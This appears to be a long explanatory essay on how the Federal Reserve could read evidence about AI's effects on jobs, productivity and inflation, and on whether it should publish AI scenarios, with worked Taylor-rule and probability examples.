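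These results conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop isn't counted in the exposed occupations but still counts as employed. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), gives some support to this explanation. It finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees. Their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. The household survey also includes few recent graduates, so it could miss a moderate rise in their unemployment.

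The effect on the whole economy still looks small. In the Dallas Fed study *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) also linked exposure to falling employment only among younger workers, and inferred a slight effect on overall unemployment. California tracks unemployment claims by workers' exposure to AI. The California Governor's Office (2026) reported no evidence of large-scale AI layoffs in June, although claims by highly exposed workers had risen in the San Francisco Bay Area.

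In Norway, employment has diverged almost not at all between the occupations most and least exposed to AI. Hernaes and Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, analysed records of every private-sector job there. From October 2022 to February 2026, employment grew by 0.1 percent in the most exposed occupations and 0.3 percent in the least exposed. This makes it less likely that AI reduces hiring wherever firms can buy it, but Norwegian employers may have adopted AI differently from employers elsewhere.

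Slower hiring of young people is weak evidence for the scenario of a boom with job losses. It would be expected early in that scenario, but hiring had slowed across the American economy, and a general slowdown hurts people looking for their first job the most.

### How much work uses AI

The share of work hours in which people use AI is a more direct measure of its spread. Money and Banking reports a St. Louis Fed estimate that this share was between 1.3 and 5.4 percent in late 2024. Experts expect about 18 percent by 2030, though their forecasts differ sharply between the AI scenarios. If the share rose steadily from the middle of the 2024 range to 18 percent, it would be about 8 percent at the end of 2026. A much higher figure would be evidence of faster adoption, but the St. Louis Fed doesn't yet publish the measure on a regular schedule.

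The share of workers who use AI can be much larger than the share of work hours spent using it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers use AI. If each of them used it for two hours in a forty-hour week, AI would be in use for only about 2.5 percent of all work hours.

The Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks, drawing on a sample of 1.2 million. This is frequent enough for the FOMC, but the survey counts a bakery that uses AI to write advertisements as an adopter, the same as a bank that has automated its back office. Nobody can yet connect a firm's answers to its later prices, staff numbers and output.

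AI's share of electricity use also differs greatly between the scenarios. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used about 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, but that figure includes ordinary computing such as email and video. More efficient chips could reduce electricity use even as AI work increased.

### Prices and quantities together

Looking at price and quantity together can show whether a price changed because of supply or demand. If law firms charge 20 percent less to review a contract and review 30 percent more contracts, they have probably become more productive. If electricians' pay and hours both rise, demand for their work has probably grown. If the price of computing falls and customers also buy less of it, demand is weakening, as it would in a slump.

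The difference between extra demand and extra capacity matters because they call for different interest rates. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz want statisticians to record price and quantity from the same transaction instead of combining figures from different samples. Differences in quality would still be a problem, because an AI's contract review may be better or worse than a lawyer's.

In 2026, the evidence pointed mostly to demand. *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term* (Irwin, 2026) reported in September that Lisa Cook expected productivity to lower inflation only modestly, and within the next few years rather than immediately. Her view would be weakened if prices in industries that use AI heavily were still rising as fast as prices elsewhere by 2029.

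### Productivity and the J-curve

All the optimistic scenarios concern productivity, but productivity data are slow to show a change in trend. Williams points out that growth in output per hour over a year has ranged from −2 to 7 percent, and that statisticians often revise it substantially. It averaged about 3 percent in the eras of fast growth and about 1.5 percent at other times. Forecasters took several years to fully recognise the changes that began in the mid-1990s and mid-2000s.

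Some arithmetic shows why it takes so long. The economists in the Karger survey expected productivity to grow 1.2 percentage points a year faster with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. Suppose that chance and the business cycle typically move a single year's figure by 1.5 points. For the difference to be twice the typical error in the average, the FOMC would need this many years of data:

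(2 × 1.5 ÷ 1.2)² = 6.25

That is close to Cook's estimate. ArcaMax reported in February that she thought AI might take five to ten years to show up in economy-wide productivity statistics.

*Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation*, a St. Louis Fed working paper by Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), contains recent figures that illustrate the difficulty.

| Average annual growth | Last 10 years | Since early 2023 |
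|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.15% | 2.85% |
| Total factor productivity | 1.09% | 1.58% |
| Total factor productivity, adjusted for utilisation | 1.11% | 1.16% |

The last row removes the effect of companies using their workers and machines more intensively, which they can do only up to a point. Output per hour has grown 0.70 points faster since early 2023, but the adjusted measure has grown only 0.05 points faster. The acceleration also began before the AI investment boom, according to Cecchetti and Schoenholtz, so the new data centres can't have caused it. The San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?* reports that most studies of the whole economy find limited evidence of an effect from AI, possibly because it is too early to see one.

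AI might lower measured productivity before raising it, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve.

Suppose a company has 100 workers who make 1,000 units a year. The company moves five of them off production to reorganise the business around AI, and output falls to 950 units. Official figures still count all 100 workers but don't count the new procedures as output, so productivity seems to fall by 5 percent. When the reorganisation is finished, all 100 return to production and make 1,100 units. Productivity then seems to jump by 16 percent, although the real gain over the original level is 10 percent.

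Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan built this process into a model of the whole economy. In it, when the best available technology permanently improves by 1 percent, companies raise their investment in training and reorganisation by about 7 percent, and measured total factor productivity falls by about 0.4 percent.

So weak productivity figures don't show whether AI is working. In another of the model's experiments, companies prepare for a technology that is due in a year but never arrives. At first they invest much as they would for a real improvement, then they cut back and a slump follows. An optimist who attributes every disappointing figure to the J-curve would be wrong in this case and wouldn't find out until the slump began. It would help to say beforehand when the upturn should appear.

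### Errors that last for years

Early estimates of the output gap are poor, which makes the gap less useful than it seems for telling extra demand from extra capacity. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz compared the first estimate for each of 111 quarters with today's estimate for the same quarter. They took the first estimates mainly from the Fed staff and used Congressional Budget Office (CBO) figures for other years.

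The average revision to the output gap, up or down, was 1.2 percentage points. In 21 quarters the first estimate had the wrong sign, showing the economy below capacity when it was above it, or the reverse. In a Taylor rule with the usual coefficient of 0.5, an error of 1.2 points changes the suggested interest rate by 0.6 points, more than two ordinary quarter-point steps.

The errors also tended to be in the same direction for years. From 2002 to 2014, every first estimate was too pessimistic, by 1.5 points on average. If errors of 1.2 points were independent, they would partly cancel out, and the error in a four-year average would be about 0.3 points. Errors that all have the same sign don't cancel out, so waiting for more data doesn't help.

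The test probably overstates the Fed's errors somewhat. Today's estimates rely on the CBO's view of the economy's capacity, so some of the "revision" in the years with Fed figures is disagreement between the two institutions. Today's estimates could also be wrong. But these problems hardly explain why the differences changed direction and then stayed that way for years.

AI could cause a long series of errors in either direction. Interest rates will stay too high if Fed staff miss faster growth in capacity, and too low if they mistake a temporary gain for a permanent one. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz therefore want the Fed to publish its past errors beside each new estimate of the output gap, r* and u*.

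### How far one signal should move the odds

An imperfect indicator can still change the odds of a scenario by a definite amount. Take the 14 percent probability that the economists in the Karger survey gave to rapid AI progress. Suppose the chance that AI-assisted hours pass 12 percent by the end of 2027 is 60 percent with rapid progress and 20 percent otherwise (invented figures). The signal is then three times as likely under rapid progress. If it appears, the new probability is:

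(0.14 × 0.60) ÷ (0.14 × 0.60 + 0.86 × 0.20) = 33 percent

Rapid progress is still less likely than not, because it started out unlikely and the signal sometimes appears without rapid progress. If hours don't pass 12 percent by then, the probability falls to about 8 percent. The committee should decide on both numbers beforehand, because otherwise members may notice only the signals that appear.

Now suppose that data centres' electricity use also passes a threshold, and that this too, taken alone, is three times as likely under rapid progress. This second signal adds less evidence than the first, because people who use AI for more hours also use more electricity. Suppose that, among cases where hours of use have already passed their threshold, electricity use passes its own in 90 percent of those with rapid progress and 75 percent of the rest. It is then only 1.2 times as likely under rapid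 progress, and the probability of rapid progress is 37 percent. Multiplying by three again would ignore the overlap and give 59 percent.

The same mistake is easy to make with research on young workers. Several studies cover the same people in the same years, so a hiring slowdown unrelated to AI would affect all their results. Three studies that find the same gap are stronger evidence than one that the gap exists, but they don't triple the evidence that AI caused it.

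Under the economists' growth forecasts, even the rise from 14 to 33 percent adds only about 0.2 percentage points a year to expected GDP growth. The FOMC would therefore learn more from indicators of AI's effects on prices and jobs.

### A public record of the evidence

The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel tracks what experts believe about AI, but Money and Banking argues that nobody publishes a running account of what has actually happened, arranged by scenario. It proposes that the FOMC do so. The committee would name in advance the evidence most likely to change the odds of each scenario, then report on that evidence on a fixed schedule.

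The suggested indicators include costs per unit of output where AI use is highest, hiring in exposed occupations and at companies that use AI heavily, and changes in the tasks people do within their jobs. Tracking tasks could reveal effects that job titles don't show, since official figures still count someone as an accountant if they now spend the day checking AI's work.

Some of the necessary tracking already exists. Brynjolfsson and colleagues update their main results monthly on a public dashboard, as they explain in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), and Hernaes and Kostøl do the same for Norway. To link American firms' use of AI to their prices and staffing, the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Bureau of Economic Analysis would have to combine their data. The Fed can't order them to do this, but Cecchetti and Schoenholtz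 call it the most powerful customer for these statistics.

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz don't say how much evidence would justify the fast policy change they recommend. One way to judge this is to calculate how far a signal changes the best interest rate. In the earlier example, the rates were 5 percent for the shared boom (50 percent probability), 4 percent for the boom with job losses (30 percent) and 2.5 percent for the slump (20 percent), which gives a weighted average of 4.2 percent.

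Suppose a strong productivity report is 1.3 times as likely in the shared boom as in the other two scenarios. The report raises the average rate to 4.3 percent, which is not enough for even a quarter-point increase. Now suppose share prices fall by a third and weekly claims for unemployment benefits jump, a combination eight times as likely in the slump as in the other two scenarios. The probability of a slump rises from 20 to 67 percent, and the average rate falls to 3.2 percent. A cut of one percentage point would then be reasonable, unless inflation was much higher than the example assumes.

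Fast rate cuts in a slump are therefore easier to justify than fast rate changes in a productivity boom. To act quickly on a boom, the FOMC would need several kinds of evidence that don't have the same weaknesses, such as falling unit costs in industries that use AI, rising sales in those industries, and several quarters of lower core inflation.

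## Publishing the scenarios and answering for them

Outsiders can check the Fed's reading of the evidence only if they know which scenarios it is considering. The Fed could keep the AI scenarios in its staff's confidential briefing book, or it could publish the growth, unemployment and inflation in each one. It could also publish how it would change interest rates in each scenario.

| | Kept inside the Fed | Published without interest rates | Published with interest rates |
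|---|---|---|---|
| What the public learns | Nothing for about five years | Which risks the Fed takes seriously and how large it thinks they are | Also what the Fed would probably do about them |
| What can go wrong | Nobody outside can spot a mistake or a missing scenario | People take a scenario for a forecast | People take a conditional interest rate for a promise |

Secrecy lets the staff be frank. For example, they could work out what would happen if a particular AI company failed, which they could hardly publish without damaging the company. Public scrutiny might also make staff reluctant to change their forecast when circumstances change, according to Brookings' *Could the Fed replace the dot plot with scenarios?*

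Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, publishes scenarios that include interest rates. In June 2024 it held its rate at 3.75 percent and said it would probably cut two or three times in the second half of the year. It said it would hold off if inflationary pressure was stronger than expected and cut more sharply if it was weaker. The Riksbank went on to cut four times, by 1.25 percentage points in total, so its published path didn't stop it from moving faster.

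### Warsh's case against forward guidance

Forward guidance means announcing likely future interest rates. The Fed began using it regularly during the 2008 financial crisis, when the federal funds rate was close to zero, so the FOMC had little room to cut. By promising to keep the rate low for a long time, the committee could still bring down the longer-term rates that matter for mortgages and investment. Warsh, then a Fed governor, supported the practice, but in his Jackson Hole speech in August 2026 he said it had "overstayed its welcome".

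One of Warsh's objections is that guidance constrains the Fed's later decisions. A committee that has told everyone to expect a rate of 3.5 percent will find it awkward to set 4.5 percent, even if inflation has risen. He calls such statements "quasi-commitments".

Warsh also describes a "hall-of-mirrors problem". Suppose the Fed hints at rate cuts and bond yields fall. If the Fed then takes the low yields as a sign that investors expect a weak economy, it will become more confident that cuts are needed, even though its own hint lowered the yields. He wants investors to study the economy for themselves so that the Fed can learn something new from market prices. He argues that people without financial assets suffer most when the Fed gets this wrong, because they have to live with the inflation or the job losses.

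A central bank can describe its reaction function, meaning how it would change its interest rate if inflation or unemployment changed, without promising a particular rate. Warsh rejects this too, at least for now, for the same reasons he distrusts the Taylor rule. He adds that forecasts meant to illustrate the reaction function work "better in theory than in practice". His example is 2021, when he thinks forward guidance may have slowed the Fed's response to high inflation.

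OMFIF's *Jackson Hole 2026* (2026) objects that a reaction function could steer markets while being less prescriptive than guidance. Adam Posen, president of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, was harsher, saying in Semafor's *Warsh's hawkish turn meets its skeptics* that a central bank that decides at the last minute, with no consistent record, is "avoiding accountability" for its mistakes.

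Warsh would rather have the public judge the Fed by its results. That is a fair way to judge its record on inflation over several years, but a poor way to judge its decisions about AI. If a slump never comes, the public can't tell from the result whether the Fed assessed the risk well or was lucky.

Investors also keep guessing about interest rates when the Fed says less about them. Semafor reported that short-term Treasury yields rose on the day of the speech because investors took it as a sign that the Fed might soon raise rates. According to the Fed's September minutes, the manager of its market operations attributed part of the later rise in expected rates to the FOMC's communications.

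### Expectations anchored to the dot plot

Warsh cites one piece of new evidence, a paper by the Fed economist Engstrom (2026) called *Anchored to the Dot Plot*. Engstrom studied how outside forecasters use the dot plot, which the Fed has published quarterly since 2012.

At many horizons, the projections predicted interest rates better than surveys of forecasters, standard statistical models and several measures based on market prices. But forecasters seemed to keep relying on them for too long.

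An invented example shows how Engstrom could detect this. Suppose the December dots put the rate at 3.5 percent a year later, and by February new inflation figures point to 4.5 percent. A forecaster who still gives the old dots a weight of 30 percent will predict:

0.3 × 3.5 + 0.7 × 4.5 = 4.2 percent

This forecast is 0.7 points above the old dots and, if the new figures are right, 0.3 points too low. If forecasters use new information fully, the distance between their forecast and the old dots shouldn't help predict their error. Engstrom found that it did, clearly in surveys and more weakly in market prices.

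In December 2021 the median dot implied three quarter-point increases in 2022, but the FOMC raised the rate by 4.25 percentage points that year. Engstrom reports that surveys and market prices moved away from the December projections only gradually, although the inflation figures and the Fed's statements already pointed to faster increases.

In his speech, Warsh mentions only the slow adjustment. The finding that the dots improve accuracy on average is a reason to keep them or update them more often. Engstrom also studied projections of a single interest rate, so the results don't show whether people would cling to one of several AI scenarios. They might if the Fed published in March a growth figure for the shared boom and AI had advanced a good deal by June.

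### Bernanke's proposal

Ben Bernanke shares some of Warsh's objections to the dot plot but wants the Fed to publish more. Bernanke (2025), in *Improving Fed communications*, points out that the dots give investors several years of guidance even when the FOMC wants to give none. The dots show what each policymaker considers most likely, but not the assumptions behind it or what the policymaker would do if the economy took another course.

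He proposes a quarterly *Economic Review*, which the Fed would release with its interest-rate decision. It would contain a full staff forecast with its assumptions and, when useful, alternative scenarios. The staff would be responsible for the forecast because the FOMC tried to agree on one in 2012 and failed. Agreement is difficult because its meetings last two days and include nineteen people, many of them based in other cities.

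The policymakers would still choose which scenarios to publish. Before the meeting, the committee's leaders would settle on perhaps three or four with the staff and other members. On the first day, the committee would decide which of them, if any, to release the next day. Bernanke wants an issue to include scenarios only when they serve a purpose, such as in times of unusual uncertainty.

Bernanke also uses 2021 as an example, but draws a different lesson. The Fed thought that high inflation would be temporary. Bernanke says it could have explained why and said what it would do if inflation lasted, which would have given the public some warning of the rate increases. Warsh and Bernanke agree that the Fed relied too heavily on one expected path in 2021, but they disagree about whether describing other paths would have made it easier to change course.

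The staff need an assumption about interest rates to calculate a scenario, and Bernanke compares three ways of making one. They could use the rates implied by futures prices, which are public but soon out of date and don't show how rates would differ between scenarios. They could use the policymakers' median projection, but its assumptions are unknown. He prefers the Board staff's existing method of using a rule estimated from the FOMC's past behaviour and adjusting it with judgement.

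Readers might take any published rate path as a signal of policy, so his mock-up of the *Review* states that the rates don't necessarily represent policymakers' views. The mock-up uses staff material from June 2019 and has two scenarios, a mild recession and a fall in inflation expectations. It also has a section on the accuracy of past forecasts.

### Objections from inside the Fed

English (2025), in *Discussion of "Improving Fed Communication"*, called the proposed changes "very risky". He doubts that staff scenarios would tell the public much about how the committee would act, because a rule estimated from past decisions isn't the committee's own reaction function. English, now at Yale, was the FOMC's secretary in 2012, when the committee tried to describe its decisions under alternative scenarios and found it very hard.

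Publishing a scenario might help cause the event it describes. English gives the example of a financial-crisis scenario published when a crisis seems a real possibility. The Fed's stress test is some evidence against this, since it includes a huge fall in share prices every year without starting a panic. But investors know that the stress test is severe by design. Under Bernanke's plan, the FOMC would choose scenarios partly to show what worries it most, so including an AI slump would alarm investors much more.

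English also worries about politics. If the Fed published a scenario of a boom with job losses, members of Congress might ask it to add a version with a tax on AI, or with more money for retraining, and the Fed would then be judging policies that aren't its responsibility. It could avoid this by publishing the same bland scenarios every time, but English asks how useful those would be.

Some policymakers doubted that the plan was practical. Yung reports in *Fed Scenarios May Not Offer Clarity, Officials Say* that three regional Fed presidents said in May 2025 that the committee would struggle to agree on scenarios, let alone on their probabilities. One of them, Beth Hammack of the Cleveland Fed, also doubted that the public would understand them, though she said she was using three scenarios herself to think about tariffs. In 2024, Lisa Cook, Alberto Musalem and Christopher Waller had spoken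 in favour of using or communicating scenarios.

English would start by having policymakers explain the projections they already publish. The staff could then add occasional scenarios built around the median projection, and policymakers would approve the document. This would avoid publishing two competing forecasts on the same day, but it would also keep the dots at the centre, which neither Warsh nor Bernanke likes.

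### Do Warsh's reasons apply to scenarios without interest rates?

Warsh's objection about limiting the Fed's later choices hardly applies if the Fed publishes no rates. Saying that unemployment would reach 5.5 percent in an AI slump doesn't commit the Fed to any response. Warsh seems to see a difference, since he described three AI scenarios in public less than three months after the speech.

However, readers can work out the rates even if the Fed leaves them out. In the earlier illustration of the slump, inflation was 2.6 percent and unemployment was 0.9 points above u*. Anyone who knows the Taylor rule and has an estimate of r* can use those figures to calculate a federal funds rate of 2.5 percent. Investors would then rely on their own guess at the rate path instead of the Fed's.

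The omission also makes the scenarios harder to interpret, because readers can't tell how much the assumed rate cuts soften a slump. The Fed could address this by describing the method without publishing the rates. For example, it could say that the staff used a rule based on past decisions or, like the ECB, kept rates the same in every scenario.

The most serious remaining objection is the "hall of mirrors" problem, in which the Fed responds to market prices that its own statements have moved. If the Fed published a slump scenario in which shares of AI companies fell by 40 percent, some investors might sell, and the Fed could mistake the falling prices for independent evidence that AI was disappointing. A scenario should have less effect than a rate projection, because the Fed doesn't present it as likely. A full set of scenarios would also include booms. But the risk would be greater if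 the Fed published new scenarios just after share prices had started to fall.

Warsh's reasons are therefore much stronger against publishing a rate path than against publishing figures for growth, jobs and inflation with clear assumptions. He has not said whether the Fed will publish the AI scenarios.

### What changed in 2026

The Fed's June 2026 dot plot had 18 dots instead of 19 because Chair Warsh left out his rate projection, as Saphir (2026) reported in *Fed chair Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*. He also left out his forecasts for growth, unemployment and inflation, according to the St. Louis Fed's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026). The September dot plot also lacked his dot, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Dots Say What Warsh Would Not* (2026), so the public can see the projections of everyone on the committee except the chair.

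Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, thinks the dot plot is probably more trouble than it is worth. The dot plot's future depends partly on the communications task force, whose recommendations were still due in mid-November. Several outsiders have told the task force or the Fed what they want instead.

The Cato Institute (2026) wants the Fed to replace guidance with a published formula that links its interest rate to economic figures. The public could then predict the Fed's response without any forecast from the Fed. But if the formula resembled the Taylor rule, the rate it produced would depend on an estimate of u*, the natural rate of unemployment, and people would argue about that estimate instead.

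Money and Banking's *The Fed's Five Task Forces* recommends publishing each policymaker's rate path alongside that person's name and forecasts. If a policymaker expected a rate of 5 percent, readers could see whether the reason was high inflation or strong growth. Over time, they could also see whose view of AI had proved accurate. Bernanke fears that the resulting large table would confuse most readers and that analysts would focus on individuals instead of the committee.

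Michael Bordo, Andrew Levin and Mickey Levy made the proposal closest to scenario analysis. As Cecchetti and Schoenholtz explain in *Warsh's Communications Dilemma*, the FOMC itself would publish illustrative rate decisions under several scenarios. This would address English's complaint that staff scenarios don't show the committee's intentions, but the nineteen policymakers would have to agree. If they each gave a separate rate for each of Warsh's three scenarios, the chart would need 57 dots.

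### Choosing scenarios to suit a preferred rate

Whoever picks the scenarios can influence the interest rate they seem to support. In the earlier example, the shared boom had 3 percent inflation, and the Taylor rule gave a rate of 5 percent. If the writer instead assumes that AI brings inflation down to 2 percent, the rule gives 3.5 percent. Changing that one assumption moves the suggested rate from well above October's range to below it.

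Someone who wants higher rates can do the same by leaving out a scenario. The weighted average of the three suggested rates was 4.2 percent. Without the slump, and with the other two probabilities scaled up to 100 percent, the average is:

(0.5 × 5.0 + 0.3 × 4.0) ÷ 0.8 = 4.6 percent

Nobody has to falsify anything in either case, and each scenario might be perfectly reasonable on its own.

People have some reason to watch Warsh's choices. Before becoming chairman, he argued that AI would lower inflation, and his November scenarios included no inflation path. Few economists shared his confidence. In a survey that GlobeSt's *Trump's Fed Pick Faces Skepticism Over AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reported in February, only 13 percent expected AI to lower inflation by more than 0.2 percentage points, while 28 percent expected it to raise inflation.

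There is no evidence that Warsh chose the scenarios to justify lower rates. He supported the FOMC's rate increase in September, and unemployment rises in two of his three scenarios, an outcome that an advocate for AI would be unlikely to publicize. He may also have left inflation out of the speech simply because its subject was productivity and jobs.

Disagreement on the committee gives some protection against a biased selection of scenarios. Michael Barr, for example, thinks the AI boom is unlikely to be a reason for lowering rates, according to Yardeni Research's *Fed Officials on AI* (2026). The Fed could let any policymaker ask for an additional scenario and publish the requests the committee turned down. The Fed could keep sensitive scenarios secret, as Bernanke suggests, but it should then say that it has left some out.

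### Task-force leaders with a stake in AI

The leaders of the productivity task force work for companies that invest in AI or develop it, so people may suspect that its advice will favour those companies. The companies could benefit from lower interest rates as well as from optimism about AI. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $61 today at an interest rate of 5 percent and about $68 at 4 percent, or 10 percent more. Companies that expect most of their profits far in the future gain the most from lower rates.

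Marc Andreessen's views only partly fit the suspicion, because predicting stagnation isn't an obvious way to raise the value of AI companies. However, he blames much of the stagnation on regulation, and an AI investor could gain a great deal from looser rules. His argument may still be right, but the Fed also needs to hear it from people without that interest.

Companies also know some things long before they appear in official statistics. At the San Francisco conference, Brown reported, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe said that twice as many new businesses were starting on its platform each week as a year earlier. This could be an early sign that AI makes it easier to start a company, or Stripe may be winning customers from its competitors. The Fed would need access to the data to tell which, and people from the industry would know what to ask for. But the Fed could learn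 this by inviting executives as witnesses, without asking them to lead the work.

*Academics and CEOs dominate Fed advisory boards* (Halaschak, 2026) describes the task forces as advisory boards, so they can't set interest rates. *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of Fed's new task forces evaluating operations* (Rugaber, 2026) reported in July that Fed-watchers saw the task forces as a sign that Warsh wanted to persuade his colleagues to accept changes rather than impose them.

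The FOMC's vote is the strongest safeguard, because an adviser would have to convince a majority of its twelve voting members. But the vote protects the decision better than the information behind it. If a task force persuaded the staff to drop a scenario in which AI keeps inflation high, the committee might vote without seriously considering that possibility. English raises the related question of whether the regional presidents would want to give the Board's staff, and so the chairman, as much control over what the Fed publishes as Bernanke's plan would.

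The Fed could reduce the problem by publishing the leaders' financial interests next to their recommendations and having economists without such interests review the assumptions about AI. It could also publish any dissent within the task force.

### A checklist for published scenarios

If the Fed publishes its AI scenarios, readers can check them with five questions. The right-hand column applies the same questions to Warsh's November remarks, which were only a first description.

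| Question | Warsh's remarks in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Does the Fed state its assumptions about AI, how fast companies adopt it, and interest rates? | General descriptions, with no numbers and no interest rates |
| Does at least one scenario have AI keeping inflation high? | No inflation path in any scenario |
| Does each scenario have a probability, or does the Fed explain why not? | No probabilities; Warsh called the scenarios illustrative and said many other outcomes were possible |
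| Does the Fed name the indicators that would count for or against each scenario? | None named |
| Has the Fed set a date for comparing the scenarios with what happened? | No date |
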